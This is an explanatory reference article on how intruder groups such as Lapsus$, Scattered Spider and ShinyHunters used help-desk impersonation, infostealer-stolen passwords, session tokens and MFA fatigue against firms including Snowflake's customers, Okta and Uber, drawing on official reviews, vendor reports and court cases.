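# Social engineering of help desks and credential theft against technology firms

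## How companies decide who is an employee, and who exploits it

Social engineering means getting into a system by deceiving someone who can grant access. That person may be an employee who approves a login she did not start, or a help-desk worker who resets an account for a caller he believes is a colleague. Credential theft means stealing or buying whatever a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, one-time code, key or token. Since about 2021, intruders have used both against large technology companies, including Okta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber, and against customers of the cloud data company Snowflake. They took source code and customer records and often demanded money. Companies that build AI models use the same kinds of staff accounts, and they also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which are worth copying.

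### One employee's day

When an engineer at a software company types her password, the login system compares it with what it has on file. A match shows only that whoever is typing knows the password. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical standard on logins, defines authentication as establishing that the person seeking access controls the secrets used to log in. Under the standard, a successful login gives "reasonable risk-based assurance" that today's user is the same one as last time. The standard is written for federal agencies, though companies may adopt it.

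Passwords leak, so the company also asks for a second proof of identity, which is called multi-factor authentication (MFA). The engineer's phone shows a prompt and she taps to approve. The tap shows that someone with access to the phone pressed a button, but someone else may have started the login. Temoshok and colleagues grade logins on three levels by how hard they are to subvert. The lowest accepts a single factor. The middle level requires two distinct factors, and the service must also offer a phishing-resistant option, a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine site. The top level requires such a key, stored in hardware from which it cannot be copied.

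Having logged in once, she does not have to log in again for email, the code repository or the payroll system. Under single sign-on (SSO), one identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra, checks her identity and then confirms it to every other application. The standard's term for such an application is "relying party". The payroll system, for example, relies on the provider's confirmation and never sees her password or checks her identity itself.

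Single sign-on concentrates a great deal of trust in one place. According to FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that the two US agencies and their foreign partners updated in July 2025, members of one intruder group have in the past added their own identity provider to a victim's single sign-on. This let them sign in as any employee, even after the victim changed its passwords.

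When the engineer logs in to the code repository, the service gives her browser a session token, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each request. She can then close the repository and reopen it without logging in again. The service may treat anyone who has a copy of the token as the engineer. It checks her password and phone before issuing the token and doesn't check them again until the token expires.

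An employee who loses her phone can no longer approve login prompts, so she calls the help desk. This begins account recovery, the procedure for restoring access to someone who has lost a password or a second factor. Temoshok and colleagues recognise four general methods: a code the user saved in advance, a code sent to an address on file, help from a contact chosen beforehand, and a repeat of the original identity check. They also allow a service to use another method, such as a conversation with one of its agents, if it has analysed the risk and documented the choice. A call to a company help desk would often fall into this last category.

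These methods differ widely in strength. A saved code must contain at least 64 bits of randomness, or about 18 billion billion possibilities. A code sent to the user needs only six digits, or a million possibilities, because its safety depends mostly on who can read messages at that address. An intruder who has moved the user's phone number to his own SIM card (a SIM swap) can read codes sent to that number. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a telephone conversation, because its strength depends on what the help-desk worker asks and whether a stranger could have looked up the answers.

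After recovery, the user can register new credentials. The engineer registers a new password and phone, and the company then accepts them as proof of her identity, regardless of what she proved that morning. If a stranger had called and passed the checks, the company would accept the stranger's phone as proof of her identity instead.

The standard treats an ordinary change of phone differently. An employee who can still log in and wants to add a second device must first authenticate at the highest level her account supports or the highest level at which the new device will be used, whichever is lower. Recovery exists for people who cannot do that, so even an account with a strong login is only about as secure as the phone call used to recover it. The one backstop is a notice that the standard requires to be sent to the account holder after every recovery. She can then raise the alarm, but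 this helps only if she reads the notice before the intruder has finished.

### Valid access and software flaws

The more familiar way into a computer system is through a software flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its developers never intended. Because the flaw is in a specific part of the program, a reviewer can find it by reading the code, and the maker can issue a patch that closes that route for customers who install it. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if intruders exploit it before the maker has a fix.

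Suppose a stranger signs in with an engineer's password and a phone that the help desk has just registered in the engineer's name. The password is correct, the stranger approves the prompt on the phone, and the identity provider sends the payroll system a genuine confirmation. An auditor could read every line of the code involved and find no error, because the software worked as designed, but for the wrong person. If this is a flaw, it is in the company's procedures, which set how much evidence a help-desk worker needs before resetting an engineer's account.

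Intrusions that use valid credentials are also hard to spot afterwards. The most detailed official study of such intrusions is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board found that intruders, once inside, searched for more credentials that staff had stored carelessly, for example in spreadsheets and chat messages. Using these credentials also made the intruders' activity look like a legitimate user's in the logs.

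The two kinds of attack overlap in practice. Some of the groups that the Cyber Safety Review Board studied did get in through software flaws, though always known ones for which a patch existed. Flaws mattered more after entry. One security company told the Board that 40 to 60 percent of Lapsus$'s compromises involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which many companies keep their user accounts and permissions. So these intruders did use exploits, but no novel ones.

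### The groups and their names

Most of the people in these cases come from a loose online network known as the Com, short for "the Community". MITRE's *ShinyHunters* (2026), an entry in the US research organisation's catalogue of intruder groups, places ShinyHunters in the Com alongside members of Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider. Krebs on Security (2026), the security journalist Brian Krebs's site, contrasts the newest offshoot with the "highly regimented" ransomware groups based in Russia. Five names recur and are listed here in order of first known activity.

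| Name | Active | What the name covers | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters | Since at least 2019 | Theft of credentials and personal data for resale or extortion | UNC6240, Bling Libra |
| Lapsus$ | 2021 to 2022 | Extortion group based mainly in the UK and Brazil, with 8 to 10 known members in April 2022 | DEV-0537 |
| Scattered Spider | Since 2022 | English-speaking group known for impersonating employees to help desks | UNC3944, Octo Tempest, Muddled Libra, Oktapus |
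| UNC5537 | 2024 | The intruders who entered the accounts of Snowflake's customers | |
| Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters | In use by February 2026 | Joint brand of people tied to three of the groups above | SLSH |

Labels for hacking groups have multiplied partly because each security company sees only the intrusions it investigates, groups similar ones together, and names the cluster itself. The security firm Mandiant uses "UNC" followed by a number for a cluster it has not yet tied to a known group. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, uses "Libra" for criminal groups, so it calls Scattered Spider "Muddled Libra" and ShinyHunters "Bling Libra".

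Two companies may draw the boundaries of a cluster differently, and official documents can differ in the same way. In 2023 the Board listed "0ktapus" as one of several groups related to Lapsus$, while the FBI and CISA list Oktapus as another name for Scattered Spider. The Board's review therefore covers part of what later reports call Scattered Spider, as well as Lapsus$.

People also move between groups. By some accounts, Lapsus$ formed out of two earlier groups, Cyberteam and Recursion Team, and in mid-2022 a faction left to form another, the Nwgen Team. Members of different groups used much the same techniques, so comparing techniques, one of the usual ways to tell intruders apart, does not work for these groups.

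More recently, the intruders themselves have made attribution harder by trading on old names. Unit 42's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* describes the joint brand as probably made up of people tied to Scattered Spider, ShinyHunters and Lapsus$. Trustwave SpiderLabs' *Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters* calls it an umbrella brand that appropriates the older groups' reputations. If Trustwave is right, a claim of responsibility under that name is decent evidence that somebody wants to frighten a victim but rather poor evidence of who broke in.

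Court cases provide firmer evidence, at least about individuals. In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Harrods and Co-op (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*). In June 2026 Owen Flowers, 18, and Thalha Jubair, 20, pleaded guilty in Britain over a 2024 attack on Transport for London, which runs the capital's public transport. Krebs (2026), in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*, calls both key members of Scattered Spider. A court sent them to prison the following month (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks*). In the United States a judge gave Noah Urban, 20, ten years in August 2025. Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old Scot, received six years in November 2026 for his part in a phishing campaign that stole more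 than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*).

However, a guilty plea settles only the charges it covers. US prosecutors have also charged Jubair, and their indictment alleges that he and other members of the group carried out 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, which led to at least $115 million in ransom payments. Those figures remain unproven. *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that a Canadian cybersecurity executive had been arrested in the FBI's ShinyHunters investigation. That charge is also unproven, but if it holds up, it will challenge the view that these groups are made up of teenagers.

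### The Cyber Safety Review Board's puzzle

The Board was a panel of US officials and private-sector specialists that reviewed major cyber incidents. It had no regulatory powers, and assigning blame was not part of its job. Its second review covered Lapsus$. For that review, members interviewed or wrote to nearly 40 organisations and individuals, including victims, security firms and police forces, and read about 130 public sources. Experts could not agree on which group had carried out which attacks, so the Board did not conclusively attribute any attack to Lapsus$. It studied techniques shared by a wider set of groups, and named victims only if they consented or the public record already identified them.

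The Board's evidence is limited because it could not compel testimony and some companies known to be victims refused to take part. It approached companies that had already disclosed a breach, so its evidence over-represents the more forthcoming ones. Many of its factual statements rest on unnamed interviewees, whose accounts outsiders cannot check and who sometimes contradicted one another. For example, the FBI told the Board it had no evidence that anyone had paid Lapsus$ a ransom, while other experts said some victims had.

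There was little disagreement that Lapsus$, a loosely organised group with several juvenile members, repeatedly broke into some of the best-resourced and best-defended companies in the world. Researchers did not see it use any zero-days. One researcher had watched a future member post about breaking into networks at the age of 11 or 12. In March 2022 British police arrested seven people in connection with the group. Five days later it announced that it was "back from vacation" and posted a sample of newly stolen data. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked what companies could expect from professional crime syndicates or state intelligence services if a group like this could get past their security programmes so easily. In *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks*, Joyce (2023), a Board member, stressed that the techniques were cheap and well known.

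The Board found weaknesses across all the targets it studied in how organisations establish who a user is and what that user may do. It also found that expensive software for protecting laptops and servers did little to protect employees' identities from social engineering. Many of these companies had good defences against attacks on their machines but much weaker ones against a plausible caller. Companies with several mature layers of defence either repelled Lapsus$ or recovered quickly, which suggests that the weakness was common but not inevitable.

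The finding that attackers used no novel exploits applies to 2021 and 2022. MITRE now records that ShinyHunters has exploited a zero-day in Oracle's PeopleSoft business software, so at least one group from this network no longer relies only on deception and stolen credentials.

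## Stolen passwords and tokens, and the Snowflake customer breaches

An intruder can log in as an employee without deceiving anyone if the employee's password is already for sale. Many passwords reach criminal markets through infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from a computer. In 2024 a small group of intruders used such passwords to take data from at least 165 Snowflake customers. Criminals had held some of the passwords for more than three years.

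### From an infected computer to a stranger's login

A contractor who does some work for a retailer on his home computer might download a pirated game that contains an infostealer. *M-Trends 2025* (2025), the security firm Mandiant's annual account of the intrusions it investigates, reports that people also pick up infostealers from email attachments and compromised websites. The malware copies the passwords saved in the browser, along with its cookies, the small pieces of data in which browsers keep session tokens. Whoever spread it was probably not targeting the retailer, whose password was saved in the browser alongside the contractor's passwords for shopping and games.

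The retailer's security staff are unlikely to notice, because they don't monitor the contractor's home computer. Staff who work only on company laptops can also be exposed, because some browsers synchronise saved passwords between machines, so a work password can end up on an employee's personal computer without her typing it there. A contractor's machine is a particular worry because it may hold logins for several clients. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Mandiant's warning that these logins often carry administrator-level privileges.

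Criminals call the data from an infected computer a "log". They sell logs in bulk or one at a time, and give many away. A log also shows which websites the person used and sometimes which software was on the computer. Buyers can search for either, so someone who wants to rob users of a particular cloud service can find people whose passwords for it have leaked. According to Mandiant, a group it calls TRIPLESTRENGTH used passwords and cookies from infostealer logs to take over cloud accounts and mine cryptocurrency on them. The intruder who entered Uber in 2022 had probably bought a contractor's password in a market for such logs.

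Some sellers, known as access brokers, break into a company themselves and hand the working access to another group, often one that deploys ransomware. In 2022 the median time between the break-in and the handover was more than eight hours, and by 2025 it was 22 seconds, according to Mandiant figures reported by SecurityWeek. Mandiant's researchers think the two sides now work together more closely. In many cases the broker may install the second group's malware automatically instead of advertising the access on a forum. A security team that waits until the next morning to deal with a small infection may therefore be too late.

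Passwords stolen by infostealers usually stay usable longer than stolen session tokens, which services set to expire. No software patch can make a stolen password useless. It keeps working, even years later, until someone changes it, closes the account or adds a second proof of identity. The employee may not know to change it, because a well-made infostealer runs without any visible sign. Nobody can recall the stolen copies, and Mandiant warns that they stay available to criminals indefinitely.

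Specialists disagree about whether to require regular password changes. Mandiant recommends them, to limit how long a stolen password is useful. The US federal login standard by Temoshok and colleagues forbids services to demand changes on a schedule, but requires them to force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised a password. That rule is sensible, but it depends on the company discovering the compromise, which for infostealers usually means searching the criminals' logs or paying a firm that does. Even a prompt change fails if the employee makes it on a computer that is still infected, because the malware can copy the new password too.

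It is hard to tell how many intrusions begin with stolen credentials. They started 16 percent of the intrusions in 2024 whose origin Mandiant could establish, up from 10 percent in 2023. The share was 35 percent among intrusions into cloud systems. The overall share fell to 9 percent in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, while Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts software exploits at 32 percent. These shares cover Mandiant's clients and leave out cases it could not explain, which were about a third of the total in 2024. Stolen credentials may well account for many of those cases, because a login with the right password leaves little for an investigator to find. SANS, a security training organisation, also calls their role "possibly underreported".

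### The 2024 campaign against Snowflake's customers

Snowflake runs a cloud service in which companies store and analyse large amounts of data. Each customer has its own account, which Mandiant calls an instance, and in early 2024 each customer decided whether its users needed more than a password to log in. At the end of 2023 criminals learned that many large companies had put sensitive customer data in accounts protected only by a password, according to Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (2024). They then searched darknet markets for Snowflake passwords. Mandiant thought they had probably collected these from many sources of infostealer logs, as iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* reported.

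Mandiant published its main account of these intruders, *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion*, on 10 June 2024, and TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024) quotes its central findings. The earliest activity Mandiant had seen against Snowflake customers dated from 14 April, and Snowflake became aware of it almost six weeks later, on 23 May. By the time of the report, the two companies had notified about 165 organisations that they might be exposed.

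Mandiant traced the break-in to exposed credentials for every victim that hired it to investigate, but this finding covers only its own clients among the 165. Mandiant and Snowflake together reported a broader figure: at least 79.7 percent of the accounts the intruders used had previously leaked credentials. A search of the leaked data could therefore, in principle, have warned the customer in roughly four out of five cases. The remaining passwords may have leaked without leaving a trace that the two companies could find, or the intruders may have got them some other way.

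At least six kinds of infostealer malware stole the passwords. The oldest infection that Mandiant could link to a password used in the campaign dated from November 2020, so that password had been in circulation for almost three and a half years by April 2024. In several investigations, Mandiant found that the infected computer belonged to a contractor who also used it for gaming and pirated software.

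Mandiant listed three safeguards that the affected accounts lacked. The first was MFA, which would have required an intruder with the correct password to also have the user's phone or security key. Customers had also left passwords unchanged, in many cases for as long as four years. Changing a password at any point after the infection would have made the stolen one useless, unless the new one leaked too. The accounts also had no network allow list, a setting that accepts logins only from specified internet addresses, such as those of the company's offices. Such a list would have blocked an intruder logging in from any other address, even with the correct password.

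Any one of the three would probably have stopped most of these logins. Mandiant saw nothing particularly novel or sophisticated in the campaign, although the intruders had a custom tool, which it tracks as Frostbite. It blamed the campaign's reach on the growth of the infostealer market.

One of the Snowflake customers breached was AT&T, the US telephone company, which lost phone and text records for about 110 million people, nearly all its customers. The records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. *Wired* reported that AT&T paid a hacker $370,000 to delete them. Other victims included Ticketmaster, LendingTree, Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* also lists the bank Santander.

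The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* gives the fullest account of the damage. The group stole billions of records, including bank details, payroll records, and passport and social security numbers, and offered data for sale on criminal forums. Victims paid more than $2.5 million in ransoms, and the companies' losses exceeded $9.5 million, not counting harm to at least 100 million of their customers. The department says the intruders compromised at least 165 organisations, whereas Mandiant had described about 165 as potentially exposed. The department also dates the start of the conspiracy to February 2024, two months before the first activity that Mandiant reported.

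Paying did not always end the extortion. The department says one of the intruders threatened at least one victim again, saying he would release more of its stolen data. After the first arrest, another intruder posted what he claimed were the AT&T call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. If the logs were genuine, at least one copy of the data survived even though AT&T had paid to have it deleted.

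### The prosecutions

Two of the intruders have pleaded guilty. Connor Moucka, a Canadian software engineer who used the names "Judische" and "Waifu", was 25 when Canadian police arrested him on 30 October 2024. Canada extradited him to the United States in July 2025. He pleaded guilty on 5 August 2026 to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. Prosecutors say he personally made at least $495,000. His sentencing was due on 27 October 2026, and he faced at least two years in prison and up to 30 more. Krebs had linked him to data breaches and voice phishing against US companies going back to at least 2020, so buying passwords was only one of his methods.

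Cameron Wagenius was a US Army soldier stationed in South Korea when he took part in a hacking and extortion scheme under the name "Kiberphant0m". On 25 September 2026, a federal court sentenced him to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay victims $294,978, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026).

Prosecutors accuse a third man, John Binns, an American who also faces an indictment over a 2021 breach at T-Mobile. Krebs's sources say Binns has left prison in Turkey and obtained Turkish citizenship, which would protect him from extradition. The Snowflake charges against him remain unproven.

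### Who was responsible

In the first days, it was unclear whether the intruders had broken into Snowflake itself. The security company Hudson Rock claimed in a post that someone had used a Snowflake employee's account to reach customer data. Snowflake disputed this, and Hudson Rock later deleted the post. Snowflake did admit that an intruder had used a former employee's credentials to enter demonstration accounts, which it said held nothing sensitive.

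Mandiant found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own environment. It was working with Snowflake on the response and had issued a joint statement with the company, so sceptical readers may want a second source. The Justice Department's account of the criminal case, which the department bases on court documents, describes stolen logins to customers' data and no break-in at the provider, although its headline refers to hacking a "cloud storage provider". Together, the two accounts settle whether Snowflake itself was breached about as well as public evidence can.

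It is an open question who should have made sure the accounts had a second factor. Cloud companies generally follow a model called shared responsibility, in which the provider secures the underlying system and the customer controls who can enter its account. Mandiant describes this as the normal arrangement and adds that customers often misunderstand it. On this view, the fault lay with companies that protected millions of people's records with a password and never changed it. Computer Weekly presented the breaches in much this way, as a failure by organisations to look after their credentials.

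Snowflake's critics blamed the product for letting customers go without MFA. Snowflake knew how its customers' users could log in, and it could have made MFA the default. Carelessness is a rather weak explanation for why scores of companies, some with large security departments, all left MFA off, and the product's design made it easy to do so. In June 2024 TechTarget asked Snowflake whether it would enforce MFA or turn it on by default, and a spokesperson pointed to a notice that the company was "developing a plan" to require it.

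Both sides have a point, but the critics have the better argument about prevention. Warning 165 customers separately protects only those whose security teams act on the advice, whereas a secure default also protects those that ignore it. Snowflake's later decisions suggest that it came to roughly the same view.

Later in 2024 Snowflake announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, as part of a security pledge it had made to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It had already said that MFA would be the default for password logins in new accounts created from October 2024. The company then spread the end of password-only logins over a longer period. The timetable in Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives these dates as estimates:

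| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | MFA becomes compulsory for everyone who uses Snowsight, Snowflake's web interface |
| May to July 2026 | New human users with passwords need MFA, and new service users may not have passwords |
| August to October 2026 | The same rules apply to all existing users |

A "service user" is an account for a program, such as one that copies sales figures into Snowflake every night. Nobody is there to approve a login prompt when the program runs, so Snowflake bars passwords for these accounts.

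The delay gives some support to Snowflake's original caution. *Planejamento para a descontinuidade dos logins com senha de fator único*, the Portuguese edition of Snowflake's guidance, says the company moved the last date from August to October 2026 after customers said the earlier timetable was too complicated. A company with hundreds of automated jobs has to find each one and give it a new way to log in, and any job it misses will stop working. Snowflake also added passkeys and authenticator apps in May 2025, which gave customers more ways to comply.

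Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026) states that Snowflake now mandates MFA on all accounts. This is broadly right, but the rule covers only people who log in with a Snowflake password. Whether people who use single sign-on need MFA depends on their employer's identity provider. In February 2026 Snowflake also introduced a tool that lets customers extend their deadlines, according to Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026). Some accounts may therefore have gone without MFA for longer than the table suggests.

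### Credentials that no second factor guards

MFA protects only the login, so an intruder who copies a valid session token can often get in without the password or the second factor. Compulsory MFA at Snowflake would have blocked the route that UNC5537 used, but infostealer logs would still have been useful to intruders because they contain session tokens as well as passwords. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* describes intruders who steal session cookies through social engineering to bypass MFA.

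In October 2023 the identity provider Okta disclosed that an intruder had got into its support system and stolen tokens from files that customers had sent. The files were recordings of the traffic between a customer's browser and the website, which support staff may ask for when a customer reports a fault. Such a recording can include the session token that the browser was using at the time.

Okta said that between 28 September and 17 October the intruder had viewed files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1 percent of the total, and had used tokens from them to take over sessions at five. Three of the five publicly described the attacks: the password manager 1Password, the security company BeyondTrust and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. An administrator at BeyondTrust uploaded a recording, and within half an hour the intruder tried to use the token in it. BeyondTrust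 blocked the attempt and told Okta on 2 October, but Okta did not confirm to BeyondTrust that its support system had been breached until more than two weeks later. In November Okta added that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system, which would help anyone planning to impersonate Okta.

The attacker got in with the password for a service account that could read support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a company laptop, and the browser had saved the password to that profile. Okta thought someone had most likely compromised the employee's personal Google account or a personal device. Mandiant describes the same weakness in browser synchronisation. Okta then blocked personal Google profiles on its laptops and let customers tie an administrator's session to a network location,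 so that a copied token would be less useful elsewhere.

After the Okta theft, Cloudflare's staff replaced thousands of credentials but missed one access token and three service account passwords, because they wrongly believed nobody was using them. A month later, in November 2023, an intruder used these to enter the company's internal wiki, bug database and source code system. Cloudflare missed them even though it knew about the theft and had a large security team working on it, so a company unaware of a leak is unlikely to do better.

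Integration tokens, which let one program access another, pose a similar problem. For example, a sales team may want the chat window on its website to add new contacts to its customer database. An administrator logs in, passes MFA and approves the connection. The database then issues the chat program a token that lets it read and change records for months without another login. The chat company holds similar tokens for all its customers, and anyone who breaks into its systems may be able to steal them all.

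In August 2025, intruders used stolen tokens from Drift, a chat program owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which many companies use to keep records of their clients. Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, first described the theft as affecting Salesforce accounts. Two days later they widened the warning after finding that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection. They advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to the program as potentially compromised.

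Google put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700. They included the security firms Cloudflare, Zscaler, Proofpoint, Tenable, CyberArk and Palo Alto Networks, the parent of Unit 42. These firms had approved a connection to a supplier, and the intruders stole the token from the supplier, so none of the firms had to make a mistake at login. Salesloft later said that the intruders had been in its account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June, months before they used the tokens, and had then reached Drift's cloud systems.

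Most of the stolen records were ordinary business information, such as contact details and support requests. But support requests can also contain credentials, and the intruders searched the records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake. Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its own services in the records stolen from it, and replaced them. One supplier's token could therefore lead intruders to a company's support records, and from there to the systems of that company's customers. In its summary of Mandiant's work in 2025, Google Cloud lists the theft of long-lived integration tokens among the ways intruders now get past standard defences.

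Okta was also a Drift customer. The intruders tried to use a stolen token to access its Salesforce account but failed, because Okta accepted connections only from specified internet addresses. The Snowflake customers breached a year earlier had lacked this control. Address restrictions suit programs better than people, since a program usually connects from a few fixed servers while employees travel and work from home. They would not have stopped the intruders from sending requests through Drift's own servers, which were on the approved list.

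## Getting past the second factor, and the Uber breach

A second factor would have stopped the intruders who logged in to Snowflake customers' accounts with only a password. When a company uses MFA, an intruder with a stolen password must also get past the second factor, and the usual methods exploit the conditions it depends on. A phone prompt works only if the person who taps "approve" also started the login. A code sent by text message works only if the phone number still belongs to the employee, and any code she types in works only if she enters it on the real site.

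### Repeated prompts

In MFA fatigue, also called push bombing, an intruder enters an employee's stolen password on the company's login page, which sends an approval prompt to her phone. If she refuses, he tries again and she gets another prompt. If she eventually taps "approve", he gets in. The system cannot distinguish an approval of her own login from one she tapped by mistake or to stop the prompts.

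The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the prompts sometimes came late at night or at other inconvenient times. In Vice's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside*, social engineering specialist Rachel Tobac said prompts can become so annoying that the target eventually accepts one.

Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that, according to the company's studies, about 1 percent of users accept a "simple approval" request on the first try. A simple approval is one the user can give without looking at the login screen, for example by tapping a button or entering a PIN. Weinert did not say how many people Microsoft studied or how it tested them, so the figure is only a rough guide.

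Even so, 1 percent is a high rate for a company with many employees. Suppose an intruder sends one unexpected prompt to each of 300 employees, and each has a 1 percent chance of approving it. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The intruder would need to prompt only 69 employees for an even chance of an approval. If training halved the approval rate to 0.5 percent, prompting 300 employees would still give the intruder a 78 percent chance.

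An intruder may need only one approval from an employee. The Board found that some intruders, once in, registered their own devices for MFA, so they no longer needed the employee's approval.

The calculation assumes that the intruder has a working password for each of the 300 employees, because ordinary MFA sends a prompt only after someone enters the right password. The 95 percent figure therefore applies to an intruder with a large collection of stolen passwords, perhaps from infostealers. It is little help in estimating the chances of an intruder who has one password and keeps prompting the same person, because Microsoft gave no figure for prompts after the first.

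The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently and are all equally likely to approve. In practice, approval rates vary between companies. Suppose nobody approves at half of them and 2 percent of staff approve at the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but an intruder who tries 300 people at a company picked at random succeeds only about half the time. A warning from one employee also makes colleagues less likely to approve.

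Detection changes the odds more than training does. Suppose the intruder tries one employee at a time, 1 percent approve the prompt, a tenth of those who refuse report it, and the security team ends the campaign at the first report. The chance that he gets an approval before anyone reports him is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9 percent. This estimate assumes a fast response and doesn't hold if he prompts everyone at once.

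Software can react faster than a security team. Weinert pointed out that repeated prompts are evidence that someone has the user's password. Microsoft's system can treat a refused login from an unfamiliar place as a sign of risk and make the user change the password, which stops the prompts. But this requires the login to look unusual, and the Board found that some intruders connected through commercial services with servers near their targets so that the location would not look suspicious.

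### The Uber breach of September 2022

The best-known case of MFA fatigue is the break-in at the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber published its account in *Security update* (2022), which it updated between 15 and 19 September. The intruder, who said he was 18, told his version to reporters and security researchers. The two accounts broadly agree but differ on some details that affect which defences would have worked.

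Uber and the hacker gave different accounts of how he got the password. Uber thought he had probably bought it on the dark web after malware infected a contractor's personal device. Fortune's *Uber employees barraged with obscene images in major hack* (2022) reports that he told the *New York Times* he had posed as a member of Uber's IT department and tricked an employee into revealing it. The trade site Cybersecurity Dive adds that he claimed to have done this by text message.

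Some outside evidence supports Uber's version. The Hacker News (2022) reported that the security company Group-IB had found infostealers on the machines of at least two Uber employees, in Brazil and Indonesia. This makes a purchase plausible but does not show that either infection exposed the password he used.

Uber said the intruder then tried repeatedly to log in as the contractor. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor did not approve any at first, but eventually accepted one.

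The intruder said he had also contacted the employee on WhatsApp, claiming to work in Uber's IT department and saying that the employee needed to grant him access. The employee gave in after about an hour, according to a screenshot, described by Vice, of the intruder's conversation with a security expert. Uber's statement does not mention this message.

In a third version, from an Associated Press report that the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY carried as *After serious breach, Uber says services operational*, the employee handed over a login code. Uber's account is better evidence here, because the company's login records would normally show whether someone approved a prompt or entered a code.

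Uber said only that the intruder then reached several other employees' accounts, which gave him higher permissions in a number of internal tools. In messages to the researcher Corben Leo, the intruder said that he connected to Uber's internal network and found a shared folder of scripts, small programs that automate routine work. HotHardware's *Uber Is Looking Into Massive Security Breach* reported that one or more of the scripts contained an administrator's username and password.

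If the story is true, Uber had left those credentials in a shared folder, and they opened its privileged access management system, made by Thycotic. Companies use such a system to protect their most powerful passwords, so an administrator's login to it can open many other systems.

Sophos' *Uber has been hacked, boasts hacker* describes a screenshot that appears to show the scripts. The Cyber Safety Review Board also lists such a script among its examples of carelessly stored credentials, but its source is a security company's blog post about Uber. The detail is credible, though Uber did not confirm it in its statement.

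The intruder announced the breach to all of Uber on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and changed a network setting so that some internal sites showed employees an obscene image. He also commented on reports in the programme through which outside researchers tell Uber about security flaws, and left an address where the researchers could contact him. Fortune reported that Uber began texting staff about the attack at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 15 September and later told them to stop using Slack.

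He sent the researchers screenshots as proof. Sam Curry, an engineer who corresponded with him, called it "a total compromise, from what it looks like", in a *New York Times* report quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2022), in *Massive Data Breach at Uber*. Uber's findings four days later were narrower:

| System | What the intruder showed or claimed | What Uber reported by 19 September |
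|---|---|---|
| Slack | Posted a message announcing the breach | Confirmed; he also downloaded some internal messages |
| Email and office software | Images of company email | He had gained higher permissions in Google's office software |
| Cloud storage at Amazon and Google | Screenshots indicating full access | No sign that he reached customer data stored there |
| Source code | Images of code repositories | No sign that he changed any code |
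| Finance | Screenshots of financial data | He viewed or downloaded information from an invoice tool |
| Reports of security flaws | Commented on them from an Uber account | Confirmed; Uber had fixed any flaws he could read about |
| Databases of card numbers and trip history | Claimed no specific theft | No sign that he reached them |

Most of these statements are compatible. The intruder could have had access to a database through an administrator's login without ever opening it, and Curry thought he mainly wanted attention. Uber said it had found no changes to its code, but he could still have read or copied some. The company was still investigating, and it had reason to word its statements carefully because its former security chief was on trial at the time over an alleged cover-up of a 2016 breach.

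Uber blamed the breach on someone affiliated with the hacking group Lapsus$. On 23 August 2023, a London jury found that Arion Kurtaj, an 18-year-old member of the group, had carried out the hack while on police bail for earlier offences. He had attacked the financial company Revolut two days before Uber, and later attacked Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*. Insurance Journal's *Lapsus$ Hacker Targeted Uber, Revolut, Grand Theft Auto Maker, London Jury Finds* (2023) describes the spree as a solo one and reports that prosecutors put the damage to Uber at nearly $3 million.

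Psychiatrists had judged Kurtaj, who has severe autism, unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the hacks, not whether he was guilty (The Record, *Autistic teen behind spate of Lapsus$ hacks sentenced to indefinite hospital stay*, 2023). In December 2023 a court sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely, according to the City of London Police (2023). The jury's finding establishes who broke into Uber, but not which account of his method is right.

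### Number matching

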